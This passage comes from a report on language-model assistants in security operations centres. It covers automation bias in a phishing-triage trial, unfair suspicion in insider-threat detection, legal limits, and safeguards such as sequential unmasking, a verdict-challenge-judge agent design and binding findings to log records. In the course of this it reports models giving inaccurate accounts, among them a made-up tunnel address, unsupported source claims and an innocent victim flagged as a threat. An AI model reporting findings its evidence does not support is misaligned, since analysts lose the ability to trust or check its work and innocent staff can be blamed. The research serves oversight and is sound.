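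Most practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The university SOC worked roughly this way, with a cautious assistant and analysts who mostly lowered its verdicts. Analysts can still miss attacks if they dismiss the assistant's cautious verdicts out of habit.

### A randomised trial with planted mistakes

To find out whether a wrong verdict causes people to miss attacks, a researcher has to control the verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports doing this with an agent that judges suspicious emails. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, and the paper emphasises how much the agent improves productivity. The trial also included deliberately wrong verdicts, and its results on those are less favourable to the product.

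The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious, and the agent classified all 93 correctly. Bono therefore created errors by reversing some verdicts and giving them plausible explanations borrowed from other emails. For example, a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

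The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had judged malicious first.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without knowing that an agent had sorted them.

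Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of which were malicious. The agent misclassified one malicious email and one harmless email. The aware group knew in advance that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as identifying a harmless one. The table shows how often analysts misjudged the emails.

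| Agent's verdict | Errors without the agent | Errors with the agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly malicious | 18% | 12% | 0.367 |
| Correctly harmless | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
| Wrongly malicious | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |
| Wrongly harmless | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |

When the agent wrongly judged a malicious email harmless, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When it wrongly judged a harmless email malicious, 54% of analysts agreed, compared with 48% who made the same mistake unaided. That difference could easily be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's malicious verdicts. Analysts with the agent also spent about 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group.

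The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of mistake is weaker than this suggests. Each analyst saw only one mistake of each kind, so each comparison has only about 50 decisions per group. By a rough calculation, a wrong "malicious" verdict could have changed the error rate by anywhere from -13 to +25 percentage points. The difference between the two effects, 29 points and 6 points, has a p-value of about 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

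A real difference between the two labels' effects is still plausible, because an analyst who reads "malicious" has something specific to look for, while one who reads "harmless" has a reason to stop looking. Liu and Gao found a similar pattern in models reviewing code, which were influenced more by false assurances than by false alarms. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, also suggests that people resist a machine's accusations.

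The order of the emails may explain part of the effect. In the aware group, the wrongly cleared email came late in the queue, among 19 harmless ones, so analysts may have been less alert by then. The blind group saw the same order without any verdicts, so its results could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's published comparison for the planted mistakes covers only the aware and control groups.

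Analysts were also partly justified in following the agent. In this trial, it labeled one in five malicious emails and 19 in 20 harmless emails "harmless", a likelihood ratio of about 0.21, so that verdict should have made a careful analyst less suspicious. Across the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, its verdicts led each analyst, on average, to raise about four fewer false alarms and miss 0.29 more attacks, or roughly 14 fewer false alarms for every extra missed attack. That is a good trade under the trial's scoring, but a SOC might disagree if one successful phishing email could give an attacker access to its network.

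### Whether to review harmless verdicts

Microsoft's agent closes emails that it classifies as harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that this reduces protection only slightly because analysts would usually agree with those classifications.

Based on the trial's figures, the share of attacks missed by reviewing only flagged emails seems to depend on the agent's accuracy. If the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, analysts who reviewed only those emails would confirm 88% of them, or about 70% of all malicious emails. If the analysts also reviewed the emails the agent had labeled harmless, they would catch 54% of the malicious ones it had missed, raising the total to about 81%. The control group found 79% without any help. Reviewing everything would therefore cut missed attacks from about 30% to 19%, but in the trial each analyst would have had to read 25 emails instead of five.

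If the agent makes no mistakes, as with the original 93 emails, the extra review adds nothing. Bono's headline result, that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assumes perfect accuracy and that nobody reviews the emails the agent labels harmless. With 80% accuracy and more malicious emails in the queue, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

### A benchmark of investigation tools

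In another randomised study with a commercial link, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, tested an AI investigation tool made by Dropzone AI, one of its corporate members. Dropzone supported the project but, according to the association, had no influence on the research's content. The study randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the tool on two alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and the other about failed logins.

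The tool's users finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster, and the association reports that they were 22% and 29% more accurate. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy on the first alert as 97% with the tool and 86% without it, and on the second as 85% and 81%. These are relative gains of only about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may come from different measures of accuracy, so it is unclear how much accuracy improved.

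Both groups were about equally confident in their answers. Virtualization Review presents this as a sign that the tool's users did not over-rely on it, but people can accept a wrong answer without feeling more confident than usual. The benchmark also used only escalated alerts in which an analyst had to confirm a malicious finding, so it can't show what happens when a tool wrongly dismisses an attack.

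### When people accept wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment outside security in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when this took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Extra work may also discourage analysts from rejecting a model's draft, since they often have to write a new report when they do.

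Experts can resist bad advice, but not always. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is not comparable with the 46% in Microsoft's trial, because the 560 assessments also included cases where the AI's advice was sound.

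*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI's advice was wrong on easy items, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it. The comparison adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and practice scores, but it can't show whether military training caused the difference or the academy attracts people who are harder to sway.

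*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews studies of AI systems that explain their output, and counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks, possibly because the paid online workers in many of the other studies had little reason to check the advice. Microsoft's trial is an exception because its participants were professionals with a realistic task and money at stake.

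Explanations from the model may not solve the problem. Some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted models to show their reasoning and sources, but others warned that a model can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer. In Microsoft's trial, all the planted mistakes came with convincing reasons. In *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues cite an earlier study of a security tool that explained its output. Analysts hardly used the tool, and it did not make them more accurate.

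### Combining field and trial evidence

Microsoft's trial provides stronger evidence about causes because it assigned people at random and experts had established the correct answers. But its participants judged only 25 emails, from an organisation whose normal traffic they didn't know. The university's analysts worked for months on real alerts from a network they knew well. However, their results come from one SOC and from volunteers who chose which alerts to give the assistant, and the researchers who built the assistant also assessed it.

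Combining the two studies gives a slightly better idea of how many of the 38 harmless verdicts that the university's analysts kept could have been wrong. If the analysts caught wrong verdicts at the same 54% rate as Microsoft's participants, they would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all four if four were wrong, so there were probably fewer than four. But if they caught only one wrong verdict in five, that chance would be about 41%, and four undetected mistakes would be quite possible.

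Their true detection rate is unknown, and it could change as people get used to the assistant. Banstola and colleagues found it reassuring that analysts questioned drafts and changed verdicts, but noted that the assistant had no official approval, which probably encouraged caution. Towards the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A SOC manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues predicted how such a habit might develop, with people skipping one review because the model has been working well, then skipping more, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing.

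A SOC could measure this by occasionally adding test tickets with known answers to the normal queue, including some in which the assistant wrongly dismisses an attack. Repeating the test over several months would show whether analysts were checking less.

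## Fairness to the people under investigation

When the added context describes a person, a wrong verdict can lead to a disciplinary hearing, a dismissal or a report to the police, in addition to the missed attacks and wasted investigations discussed so far. The person may never learn which records the model read or why it connected them.

### From an account to a person

The log in the backup-server alert lists only a service account. To accuse the administrator who has resigned, an investigator would need separate evidence that nobody had authorised the transfer, that the administrator started it, and that they meant to take the data. A model that has read the staff note can assume all three without evidence by describing the alert as "departing administrator steals backups".

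The note may have some value as evidence. Suppose the responsible administrator has recently resigned in 15% of thefts like this one and in 5% of harmless transfers. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the chance of a theft from 1% to about 2.9%. That 2.9% includes thefts by outside intruders and by colleagues who know the password. The true ratio could also be close to 1, because people who are leaving hand over their work, which can involve unusual transfers.

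Other facts about people have a similar mix of uses and risks:

| Fact | What it can help to explain | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Whether someone normally uses a system | Administrators handle sensitive systems daily, so they set off more alerts |
| Working hours | Whether a login at 02:14 is unusual for this person | Night staff and people in other time zones look abnormal next to the majority |
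| Location | Whether one person could have made two logins | A business trip can look like a stolen account |
| Language | Whether a message needs a translator | A model may misread or skip the message |
| Nationality | Almost nothing about a log record | An ordinary foreign contact can look sinister |
| Resignation | A handover, or a possible motive | It draws attention to one person |
| Past complaint | Sometimes a pattern of similar conduct | The complaint may be unproven or unrelated |

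### A victim treated as a suspect

A model can identify an attack correctly and still blame the wrong person. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of simulated records from a company with three insider threats. One insider, Jax, stole the login of a colleague, Chris, through a phone call. Seventeen minutes after the call, someone used Chris's account from an unfamiliar Mac on a home internet connection. Chris normally logged in from a phone on the company network, and his ordinary work continued that day.

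All ten models had access to the same evidence, and all connected the call to the login. Eight then judged Chris "suspicious" or a "likely threat". The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, cleared him, reasoning that the strange session didn't match his usual devices and that his own activity had carried on as normal.

The answer format may have contributed to these errors, because models had to label each employee innocent, suspicious or a likely threat, with no label for a victim. A model might have chosen "suspicious" as a way to flag Chris's account for checking. All eight errors concern one person in one simulated incident, so they don't establish an 80% error rate for victims in general.

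### How suspicion directs the search

Investigators often want to look closely at one person. In a focus group for *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021), a participant asked to "just drill down to one user" and check for things like USB use "if you suspect a specific user". Such a feature is sensible, but it produces more material about whoever was suspected first.

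In the backup case, the resignation note could lead an agent to search the administrator's email, downloads and door-badge records while ignoring the colleagues who also know the password. Suppose each search has a 5% chance of finding something odd about an innocent person. After 20 searches, the chance of finding at least one oddity is about 64%. The same searches would probably turn up something about most of the colleagues too. If a colleague did take the data, the agent is also searching the wrong person's records.

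*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a larger example, in which a system checks everyone for 1,000 signs of wrongdoing and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each sign. The chance of matching 15 particular signs chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion. But the system counts any 15 matches, so it flags about 1 in 4,400 innocent people, or 226 in a city of a million. Someone who looked only at the 15 matches in one person's file could easily mistake them for overwhelming evidence.

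The same formula shows the effect of unequal monitoring. If the system checks one person for twice as many signs and keeps the threshold at 15, that person's chance of a false flag rises from about 1 in 4,400 to about 1 in 12. Pollanen argues that adjusting the threshold cannot remove such disparities between groups. In a single investigation, though, a reviewer can at least count the searches and ask what the same number of searches would have found about a colleague. The basic model also treats matches as independent, but one late-night maintenance job could cause an odd login, an odd transfer and an odd badge record together.

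Tests of Google's insider-threat system, Facade, provide some evidence that spreading audits across more people also catches more attackers. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the system on the activity of 15 employees who had volunteered to act as insider attackers. Each day, they ranked staff by how unusual their activity was and skipped anyone audited in the previous seven days. Without that rule, the same people tended to stay near the top of the list, and the audits found fewer of the volunteers.

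### Error rates for different groups

No one appears to have published error rates by nationality, ethnicity, sex or language for an insider-threat detector or a behaviour-analytics tool. Kantchelian and colleagues write that Google checks whether "certain categories of employees" are over-represented among Facade's detections, but they don't name the categories or give any figures.

Overall error rates show how many innocent people a model can draw into an investigation. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both found all four insider-threat logs among 381 ordinary ones, but GPT-4o also flagged slightly more than 10% of the ordinary logs, or about ten false alarms for every threat. In Flynt's test, Llama 3.3 70B escalated 39 of 48 innocent employees during a period before the misconduct began, while most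 of the other models escalated one of the 48.

Facade's design deals with one possible source of unfairness. In theory, its ranking depends on a ratio called lift:

lift = chance of this person's position and this action occurring together ÷ (chance of the position × chance of the action)

A low lift means that people in that position perform the action less often than people do overall, which makes the event suspicious. A rare job doesn't lower the lift by itself, so the only specialist in a department shouldn't look suspicious just for being unusual. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this for a perfectly trained model. A real model has seen few examples of rare jobs and may judge people who hold them less accurately.

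Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, tested whether a worker's profile affects how unusual a detector rates their behaviour. The detectors were language models trained on simulated records of ordinary working days. Each day's text included a profile of the worker, with organisational details and personality scores, and a day counted as unusual if the model predicted its text poorly. Angdembay replaced the profile on 1,362 days with another worker's and left the recorded behaviour unchanged. The trained model then rated the same behaviour as more unusual, while the ratings from the original model, which lacked this training, hardly changed.

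Angdembay notes that this doesn't demonstrate unfair treatment of a demographic group. Some reaction to a person's job is appropriate, since a bulk download should look stranger for a receptionist than for an engineer. But a SOC could use the same method to test for unfairness by changing only the name or nationality in a staff record. Any change in the score could not be due to something the person had done.

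Such a swap would often be more informative than comparing how many people the model flags in each group. In a company with 50 night workers, a rise in their false-alarm rate from 2% to 4% means one more person wrongly flagged, which could easily be chance.

### Language and unsourced stories

The literature also appears to contain no published test of dialect or language bias in models that review logs or workplace messages. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It tested five areas, including law, medicine and job salaries, and found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing consistently changed models' answers. Those models answered the writer's own questions, whereas a SOC model reads messages that other people wrote. The result is a good reason to test message review for bias, but it can't show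 how large the bias would be.

*Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two closely related cases. A pilot system kept giving non-English chat logs low priority, which delayed the examination of relevant Arabic messages. In a cybersecurity firm's trial, a model summarised a harmless conversation and wrongly inferred a link between an employee and a foreign contact.

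Both stories are plausible, but Yin and colleagues give no source for either. They cite a general paper on fairness in AI in the sentence after the Arabic example, but don't identify it as the source of the pilot. They also give no details of the data, the models or the number of errors, so the stories are anecdotes and can't show how common such failures are.

An investigation can also neglect a language before a model reads anything. Yin and colleagues describe a method for searching phone messages that first filters them by keywords such as "drugs", then gives the model about 40 lines of conversation before and after each match. An English keyword list would skip most Arabic conversations, even if the model read Arabic perfectly. The surrounding lines help protect people whose messages do match, because a joke or a quotation can look like a confession on its own.

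### The case for using staff data

Withholding all personal information would hide some real attacks. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that an analyst can't properly understand why someone opened a sensitive file without knowing that person's role, team and projects. Canale's simulation supports this, since the model missed more attacks without such records.

Resignations can matter too. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, that 15% of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property. If this is even roughly right, a SOC has good reason to check transfers by people who are leaving. But the figure describes what leavers did overall, and the alert concerns one transfer by a shared account, so 15% is not the chance that the backup transfer is theft.

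Personal records can also clear people. The two models that cleared Chris relied on his usual devices and his normal work that day. If a SOC had withheld those records to protect his privacy, it would have removed the best evidence that he was a victim.

But records of someone's role can also make a guilty insider look innocent. Facade cannot detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work, and it does not cover service accounts. An administrator who stole backups through a service account could go undetected for both reasons.

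These examples suggest treating records of how people normally use their accounts differently from facts about who they are. Gelman and colleagues recommend limiting insider-threat indicators to work-related behaviour and excluding protected status, personality traits and personal activities. But they also want tools to use "psychological and behavioral" indicators and don't explain how to separate these from personality traits.

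Angdembay's results offer some support for concentrating on behaviour. When the score counted only recorded behaviour, the chance that an insider's day of misuse scored higher than one of the same person's normal days rose from 68% to 85%. The model could still read the profile, so this doesn't show that a SOC could delete profiles without losing accuracy.

Companies can also collect far more data than security requires. Gelman and colleagues describe how the clothing chain H&M kept records of the health and family problems of its employees in Nuremberg, for which a German regulator fined it €35.3 million. If a SOC connected a search tool to files like these, a model could retrieve a note about someone's debts or divorce and treat it as evidence of a motive.

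### What an impartial investigation requires

For the backup alert, the first question is whether the transfer was a scheduled job, and under the rule on task-relevant information the resignation has no place in answering it. An analyst could add the staff note later, once the log has shown that a person was probably involved. From there, impartiality has several practical requirements:

- The investigator looks for innocent explanations. These include a backup job, a handover task, a new storage provider and an error in the server's settings.
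- Both possibilities get equal effort. An agent that runs ten searches for signs of theft should search just as carefully for signs of authorised work, and should examine everyone who could have used the account.
- The report discloses the context. It lists the instructions, the retrieved passages and every search, including those that found nothing.
- The administrator gets a chance to respond. They may be able to identify the job immediately.

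Equal effort means that the investigator looks as hard for evidence of a backup as for evidence of theft. It doesn't require treating the two as equally likely. If 99 in 100 such transfers are harmless, the investigator still starts from a 99% chance that this one is harmless.

Disclosure is difficult. At the university SOC, even managers couldn't read the assistant's logs. Disclosure can also expose other people's private data or reveal how the SOC detects attacks. To reduce these risks, a company could let an independent reviewer see the full record and give the employee a version with the sensitive parts removed.

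Telling a suspect too early is also risky, because a guilty insider could delete files. The SOC can reduce this risk by copying the relevant logs before it asks any questions. Waiting until after a dismissal would give the administrator far less chance to correct a mistake.

A model's explanation of its own verdict is a poor substitute for these records. Angdembay examined a more technical kind of explanation, which identifies patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger on days of misuse. Among the insiders used to choose one such pattern, a single simulated worker accounted for 83% of its activity. Removing the selected patterns made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but no more so on days of misuse than on normal days. An explanation based on these patterns might therefore describe one earlier insider more than the person now under suspicion.

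Yin and colleagues also mention a civil case in which evidence was excluded because lawyers could not explain why a model had flagged emails as "suspicious". They give no source for this case either, but the problem is easy to recognise. An employee can dispute the claim that no backup job existed at 02:14 much more easily than the word "suspicious".

### Legal limits in December 2026

Few laws mention contextual bias in security work. The most relevant laws limit automated decisions, worker monitoring and the use of unreliable evidence.

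Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing when the effects are legal or similarly serious. Under the main exceptions, the person can still ask for human review, give their side and contest the decision. Firing the administrator based only on a model's output would raise an obvious problem under this rule, but an alert that an analyst then investigates probably would not.

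The difference depends on how much the analyst really decides. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A SOC whose analysts accept nearly all of the model's verdicts could face a similar argument. A separate EU directive restricts solely automated decisions by the police.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It could affect insider-threat tools that look for "risky" personalities, but it covers only predictions of criminal offences, not every workplace risk score.

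The Act also classes some systems as high-risk, including those that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour and those that police use to assess the reliability of evidence. A detector that scores named employees seems to count as monitoring workers, but a model that only sorts server alerts may not. High-risk systems are subject to duties on record-keeping, human oversight and informing workers. Under the 2024 text, most of these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses, to December 2027 at the latest. The current consolidated text gives employers the date that applies.

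In the United States, employees' protection depends heavily on the state. Gelman and colleagues list New York, Connecticut and Delaware among the states that require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. They also describe a Maine law enacted in 2026 that covers the type of monitoring, the data collected and its purpose. Employees who receive notice know that the company keeps logs, but they don't learn what a model concluded from those logs or gain a way to challenge the conclusion.

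Forensic codes apply mainly when a case reaches the criminal courts. The Forensic Science Regulator's code for England and Wales has had statutory force since October 2023 and requires practitioners to act objectively and impartially. The Regulator also publishes guidance on cognitive bias. The code does not cover a company's routine triage, even though that triage may determine which logs still exist when a forensic examiner arrives.

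The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply in US federal courts to machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert witness but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The evidence would have to meet the usual standards for experts, including sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. The judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. Under this rule, the administrator's lawyer could reasonably ask whether the model had reached the same verdict without the resignation note.

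## Ways to limit the effect of added context

The easiest remedy is to warn the model about misleading context, but such warnings had mixed results in the workplace experiments. Dror similarly calls it a fallacy that people can remove their biases through willpower, and adds that trying can make a bias stronger. Other methods control what the model sees, when it sees it, or which decisions it can make alone.

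### Judging the evidence before the context

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Letter to the Editor*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking for examiners who compare crime-scene evidence with a sample from a suspect:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence alone, then records an analysis and their confidence in it.
2. The examiner receives the suspect's sample and makes the comparison.
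3. The examiner documents every later change to the first analysis, and rules limit which changes they can make.

An older version of the procedure didn't limit how examiners could change their first analysis. Dror and colleagues argue that documenting a change makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. The limits could also depend on the recorded confidence, so that an examiner could revise a tentative judgment fairly easily, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by a colleague.

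An expanded version covers more kinds of forensic work and sets the order in which experts receive context. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should receive only relevant information, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist would therefore begin with the body. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a tool that helps laboratories apply the method. But the three criteria can conflict. The administrator's resignation, for example, is an objective fact, but it is highly biasing and has little relevance to whether a backup was scheduled.

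There is little evidence that changing the order of information helps. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) gave 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, a fictional case of a man convicted of rape. They filled in part of a standard questionnaire that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. They then learned that the correct result was a below-average risk, and said whether their own assessment would match it. Two of the three groups also received irrelevant details that made the man seem dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for the victim.

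| When the irrelevant details arrived | Participants | Share who departed from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 106 | 48% |
| Before the questionnaire | 99 | 76% |
| After the questionnaire | 103 | 72% |

Nearly everyone whose rating differed from the score rated the risk higher. The details clearly biased people, but showing the details later made almost no difference. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if the delay had no effect as if it reduced bias. That ratio fell to 2.75 without the 76 people who filled in the questionnaire incorrectly, so a small benefit remains possible.

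Oberlader and Verschuere suspect that sequencing failed because participants had no rule for combining the score with what they learned later. The experiment tested only the order of information and did not include the limits on later changes that Dror and colleagues proposed. A SOC could make the same mistake by having a model describe the log first, then showing it everything else and accepting whatever verdict it gives.

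Nobody appears to have published a test of the full procedure on a language model that reads logs. The procedure should be easier to enforce on a model than on a person, because software can withhold the context completely, save the first reading and list every later change. A SOC could also require each change to cite a new record. The procedure would add at least one model call per alert. The model could also anchor on its first verdict, so it may be safer to make the final judgment in a new session that includes the first description of the log but not the first verdict.

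### A verdict, a challenge and a judge

In ALERT-BENCH, agents often dismissed attacks after empty searches and did badly when they reviewed their own verdicts. Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to correct these failures. It divides each investigation among three language-model agents and an ordinary program:

1. The first agent, the Strategist, chooses the searches. The program runs them and adds the results to a shared ledger that no agent can overwrite. It records whether an empty result means that the search found nothing or that it failed.
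2. After at most five searches, the Strategist commits to a verdict. It must cite the ledger entries that support the verdict and state its confidence.
3. The second agent, the Adversary, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks the cited facts, then looks for evidence against the verdict and for gaps that could change it.
4. The third agent, the Judge, weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or orders another round of searches, up to a total of three rounds.

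The Judge escalates an alert only if there is concrete evidence of an attack, and closes one only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself to close an alert.

In one example, the Strategist classified seven successful email logins to one account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary's counterargument was that there were no failed logins or logins from outside the network, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge closed the alert, and the logins were in fact harmless.

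AIDA, using GPT-4.1, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, while the best of the five earlier methods missed 40.4%. AIDA escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with about 11% for that method. Most of the extra escalations were correct, since AIDA escalated 218 attack alerts and about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At the Illinois centre's base rate, however, escalating the same share of harmless alerts would produce about 1,200 false alarms for every ten attack alerts.

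The same alerts had inspired AIDA's design, so these results may be too optimistic. Tsegai and colleagues used 170 other alerts to adjust the agents' instructions, but those came from the same simulated company and attack. They also tested AIDA, without changing its instructions, on 337 alerts from another scenario in the same data collection. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. In the case it missed, the Strategist's search found only the original alert, and the other two agents accepted the Strategist's conclusion. There are no results for the simpler methods on this scenario, so it's unclear how much AIDA improved on them there.

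The low miss rate in the main test also depends on the kinds of attack it contained. Only five attack alerts didn't come from people probing a website, and AIDA missed four of them.

The fall in missed attacks came from the first stage, where the Strategist searched more successfully than the earlier agents. The Strategist found at least one record for every attack alert, and AIDA ran about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. The Judge didn't contribute to the fall, because all 31 times it overruled the Strategist, it closed a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The Strategist's own verdicts therefore already had the 3.1% miss rate.

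Tsegai and colleagues also removed individual agents and tested each version on 300 of the alerts. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes.

| Version | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
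| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

Only removing the Judge clearly lowered the combined score for precision and recall. The other differences, including the Adversary's contribution, could be due to chance. A SOC with a limited budget could reasonably start with the Strategist alone, which uses less than a fifth of the tokens.

The full AIDA system cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds per alert, while the cheapest earlier method cost less than 2 cents. At 24,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost about $2,600 daily. Its results also depend on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, did as well as GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, but Llama 3.1 8B caught only five of the 54 attacks.

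The Adversary sees the verdict it is checking, so it isn't a blind reviewer by forensic standards. Dror describes a 2024 case in which an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified a result, because that examiner had known the first one's conclusion. The three agents also share evidence, so a misleading ticket in the ledger could bias all of them. In the tests, the agents could search only logs, alerts and a list of machines, so it is unknown how well AIDA resists misleading tickets, threat reports or staff notes.

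### Tying each finding to a record

Evidence binding links each finding to the log record that supports it, so a person or a program can check the link. Without it, a model can guess the right answer, and an ordinary accuracy test will count the guess as correct.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens using saved logs of AI agents that had performed simulated banking tasks. In one case, an agent read a bill and sent money to the account number on it, and its saved explanation cited "in-3" as the basis for the payment. Only a table linking such labels to records could establish that "in-3" meant the bill, the obvious candidate. Without the table, the correct answer was that the evidence didn't settle what "in-3" meant.

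Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, examined 64 cases, 28 of which required the table. Without the table, Sonnet made unsupported claims about the source in 26 of the 28 cases. In 22 of these, it guessed correctly, and its answer matched the complete record. Luna made unsupported claims in 21 cases, and its answer matched the complete record in 12 of them.

When Yun and colleagues added the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna did so in 21. Across all 64 cases, the number of Sonnet's answers justified by the available evidence rose from 26 to 49. The number that matched the complete record rose only from 46 to 49, so a test of correctness alone would have missed most of the improvement.

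Even with the table, each model gave 15 unjustified answers out of 64. A simple program that matched text and looked up the labels made no mistakes and correctly declined to answer when the table was missing. Asking a second model would have been a poor substitute for this program, because both models made the same unsupported guess in 11 cases without the table.

The study covered only 13 kinds of banking task, and the models answered with reasoning switched off. It also tested exact matches between labels and records, which are easier to check than a claim that a transfer was theft.

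A SOC could apply the method by giving every log record a permanent identifier and requiring the model to cite one for each factual claim. A program would then check that the record exists and contains the address, account or file hash named in the claim. This would probably have caught the university assistant's malware error, because no log record showed the malware sample on the machine. It would also have caught the tunnel address that the assistant made up.

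Binding can't show that a conclusion follows from the evidence. In Canale's simulation, the models cited only real events, but the models still dismissed attacks. Binding also requires the SOC to preserve the identifiers when software shortens or summarises the logs, because nobody can check a citation to a record that a summary has merged with others.

### Cleaning and labelling the context

A SOC can remove suggestive text before the model reads an alert. In code review, deleting misleading descriptions restored most of the missed detections. In triage, the text to remove could include an alert title such as "possible data theft", a link to a malware report that a rule attaches to every alert, and the verdict on an earlier ticket.

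Some suggestive details are part of the evidence, but it may be possible to hide them for part of the work. Dror notes that a pathologist can't avoid seeing a dead person's race during an autopsy, but another pathologist could assess the X-rays without knowing the person's race. Similarly, one model could use a transfer's time, size and destination to judge whether it is unusual, without seeing whose account was involved.

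Removing too much context can hide useful clues, as it did when the reworded question in SIABench no longer mentioned a PHP file. One compromise is to have the model read the log first with neutral labels in place of names such as "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat", then again with the names restored. This requires a second model call, and no triage study appears to have measured whether it reduces errors.

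When a SOC wants to keep added context, labeling each item with its source and age can help. The label should state who created the item, when someone last confirmed it, and which machine or account it concerns. Without a date, a model cannot detect that an asset record describes a backup provider the company no longer uses.

Models don't always make good use of labels, as the experiment with reprinted news reports showed, so it's safer to have ordinary software act on the labels where it can, for example by excluding tickets from before the last relevant policy change. Someone has to keep the dates accurate, though, and a strict age limit will sometimes remove a useful entry, such as an old address that an attacker has started using again.

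Software can also merge copied sources so that the model doesn't count them as separate evidence. Some copies are indirect. For example, an analyst might close a ticket as "malicious" because of a threat-list entry, and a model might later count the ticket and the entry as two separate reasons for suspicion.

To merge sources correctly, the software needs to know where each one got its information, because independent reports can have identical text. In the earlier example, three independent threat lists raised the chance of an attack to 69%, but mistakenly merging them into one would leave it at 5.7%. When the origin is unknown, it would be better to keep the entries, mark them as possible copies, and calculate the result both with and without merging them.

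### Rules on which alerts a model may close

A SOC can also limit the damage from a biased verdict by restricting which alerts a model may close. Canale first tested a simple version in the simulated company. The model could close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alerting software's risk score was below 0.9. With this rule, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite hid 11 of the 39 detected attacks instead of 17, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

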